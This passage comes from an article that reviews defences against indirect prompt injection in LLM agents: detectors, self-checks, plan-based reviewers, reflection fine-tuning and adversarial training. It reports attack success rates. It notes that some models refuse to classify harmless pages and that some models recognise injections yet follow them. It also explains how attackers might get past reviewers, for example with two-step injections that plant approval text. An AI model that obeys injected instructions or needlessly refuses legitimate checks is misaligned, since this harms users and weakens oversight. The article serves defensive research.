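An agent may read ten pages to answer one question. If false alarms on different pages are independent, an FPR of 14% with GPT-6 Astra as the checker would mean at least one false alarm in nearly four out of five such tasks, compared with about one in three with Opus 5.5. Ordinary browsing could produce fewer false alarms, since the clean pages in this test were copies of pages that had attracted injections.

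Some models also refuse to check pages for injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages, including 18% of the clean ones in HTML format. Treating refusals as detected injections would block many harmless pages, while ignoring them would let attacks through.

BrowseSafe-Guard did better than the large models overall, although it has only 0.8 billion parameters. Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms on two of the three formats, but it missed more injections. With a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard's FPR fell to about 1% and it still caught at least 83% of injections, which is better than Opus 5.5 on both counts. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. During training, it had to score each attacked page higher than the clean copy, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.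 However, it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

The 74% figure comes from injections that nobody had tuned against the reviewing model, so it doesn't show how well a self-check would resist an adaptive attacker.

Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against the detector BrowseSafe-Guard, but not against a self-check. The detector screened pages for an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked 94.5% of those containing the original injections. The attacker then had up to 64 attempts at each task, revising the injection after each failure. It succeeded on 84.2% of tasks with the detector and 93.6% without it. With eight attempts, the figures were 60.4% and 78.9%. The detector slowed the attacker but gave little protection against a persistent one, though a larger model might be harder to fool.

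### Reviewing in the same conversation or a fresh one

In *BrowseSafe++*, each model judged the page in a fresh conversation. A developer could instead ask the agent to check itself partway through its task, when it has already read the injection and may have started to follow it.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested both approaches on a related attack. The attacker plants a false fact, a preference or an instruction in the agent's prompt or tools, and it keeps affecting later answers. One example is a rule to always recommend Python. The paper's term for this is contamination. The models it tested are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

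When models checked themselves in the same conversation, contamination fell by 45% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 20% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and didn't change on GPT-4o-mini. It rose on Claude Sonnet 4, but only by two cases in 20.

In a separate experiment, each of eight models checked its response in a fresh call that excluded the contaminated conversation. Contamination fell for every model, by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%).

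This suggests that a fresh conversation is better, but GPT-4o-mini was the only model in both experiments. Its contamination fell from 10 of 20 cases to 5 of 20 with the fresh check, a difference that could be due to chance with so few cases.

The fresh check worked best on false facts, probably because the model could compare them with what it already knew. It was weaker on planted preferences. An injection in an email is usually more like a preference, since the model can't tell from general knowledge whether an unfamiliar address belongs to an attacker or the user's accountant. An email agent might therefore benefit less than the average suggests.

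DeepMind's self-reflection check falls between these two designs. Its reviewer hasn't started the attacker's task, but in the version that worked best, it still reads the attacker's email.

### A reviewer that never sees the untrusted content

The user instruction classifier, which kept the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 to 3.0%, also excludes the attacker's email from the review. A separate model receives the user's request and the agent's response, including any planned tool call, but not the retrieved content. It then judges whether the response is plausible given the request. If the user asked for a summary and the agent plans to send an email, the model can detect the mismatch without the content that caused it.

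The attacker can reach this reviewer only through the agent's response. The trigger would have to make the agent write a tool call containing text that persuades the classifier, such as a note in the email's body saying that the user has approved it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes this as a two-step injection and suggests removing or paraphrasing such text before the classifier reads it.

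The classifier has more trouble when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. Suppose a user asks the agent to read new emails and forward the work-related ones to a work account. An injection could make the agent forward them to the attacker instead. If the user's request didn't give the work address, the classifier has nothing to compare the attacker's address with. A self-check that reads the email could detect that the address came from a stranger. Hiding the untrusted content protects the reviewer but also removes evidence it sometimes needs.

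The classifier may also block actions that the user wants. A request to "sort out my trip" could reasonably lead to an email to a hotel, a calendar entry and a payment, none of which the user mentioned. DeepMind's team didn't measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions. The team describes it as similar in concept to AlignmentCheck, which would raise far more false alarms than correct ones when attacks are rare. The team warns that its classifiers probably fit the simple test scenario too closely, because every attack needed only one extra tool call.

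Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, developed the same idea further. Before the agent acts, a separate planner reads only the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes down the actions that the request should need. The software then compares each of the agent's tool calls with this plan:

- If the tool and its settings match the plan exactly, the call goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't in the plan, the software blocks the call.
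- If the tool is in the plan but the settings differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week", or a change in what the user wanted.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a fixed set of 1,054 attacks, using DeepSeek-V3.2. To make the agent easier to hijack, they told it to carry out any command it found in a tool's output. The ASR was 72.8% without PlanGuard and zero with it, and the FPR was 1.49%. The language model reduced false alarms. When the software blocked every call that didn't match the plan exactly, the ASR was also zero, but the FPR was 27% on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other.

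The zero ASR is less impressive than it looks because the attacker in this benchmark usually tries to trigger a tool that the user's request doesn't call for, which is the easiest kind of attack for PlanGuard to block. A request such as "pay the bill in the email" is harder because the planner can predict a payment but can't know the amount or the recipient without reading the email. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation.

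The PlanGuard paper argues that its defense would also resist adaptive attacks, but it didn't test any. The argument is strong for the planner, which never receives the attacker's text. It is weaker for the language model that judges differences in settings, because that model also reads the agent's reasoning. The agent wrote that reasoning after reading the untrusted content, so an attacker might be able to plant a persuasive justification in it.

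### Does better reasoning make self-reflection work?

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* predicts that self-reflection will become more useful as models get better at reasoning before they answer. The report found that more capable Gemini models weren't reliably harder to hijack, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack. But it cites early evidence from Zaremba and colleagues (January 2025) that greater capability can improve robustness when models also reason deliberately.

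The *BrowseSafe++* results fit part of this prediction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, caught only 11% to 16% of the injections, while several leading models of 2026 caught more than 95%. But the newer models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and Sonnet 5 could recognize almost every injection but still followed many of them.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* offers more direct evidence, from agents trained to reflect before each action. The researchers took records of agents completing tasks correctly and inserted injections into the tool outputs. At each step, the agent being trained proposed three actions, some of which obeyed the injection. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote an explanation that restated the user's goal, pointed out the injection, and compared the correct action with the proposed ones and their likely consequences. The researchers trained the agent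 to write this kind of explanation and then take the correct action.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without any attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 28% to 37% for Llama but fell from 61% to 52% for Qwen.

Both the training and the reasoning seem to matter. When the researchers turned off the trained Qwen agent's reasoning, its ASR rose to 14.3%, close to the original model's. But the original model also reasoned before acting, and at greater length, so reasoning alone wasn't enough.

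In another experiment, the researchers trained a version of the Qwen agent to restate the user's goal and point out the injection, but not to compare correct and incorrect actions. Against an adaptive attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 65%, compared with 17% for the full method. Learning to point out an injection did little to stop the agent from following it, because the agent also had to learn what to do instead. A YES or NO check for injections avoids this problem if the software blocks the action after a YES, because the agent doesn't have to act on its own warning.

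### What Google did with Gemini 2.5

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, a method called adversarial training. DeepMind's team used its automated attacks to produce thousands of triggers that worked, then collected training examples of the model ignoring those triggers and completing the user's task. To get these examples, the team added the warning defense to the prompt and used the user instruction classifier to filter out responses that still obeyed the attacker. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

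The table shows the ASR of adaptive attacks on each model without any added defense.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The training almost eliminated Beam Search attacks, which use random tokens, but did much less against TAP, which uses ordinary sentences. In the calendar case, TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time. This weakness would not have shown up in a test with old triggers. On 1,799 prompts with triggers optimized against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate was 92% on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

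On Gemini 2.0, self-reflection held up best against adaptive TAP and worst against adaptive Beam Search, the opposite of the pattern for the training on Gemini 2.5. If self-reflection did the same on Gemini 2.5, it would help most against TAP, where the training helped least, but DeepMind's team reported no test of this. In the calendar case, adaptive TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time against the trained model with the warning added, compared with 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning.
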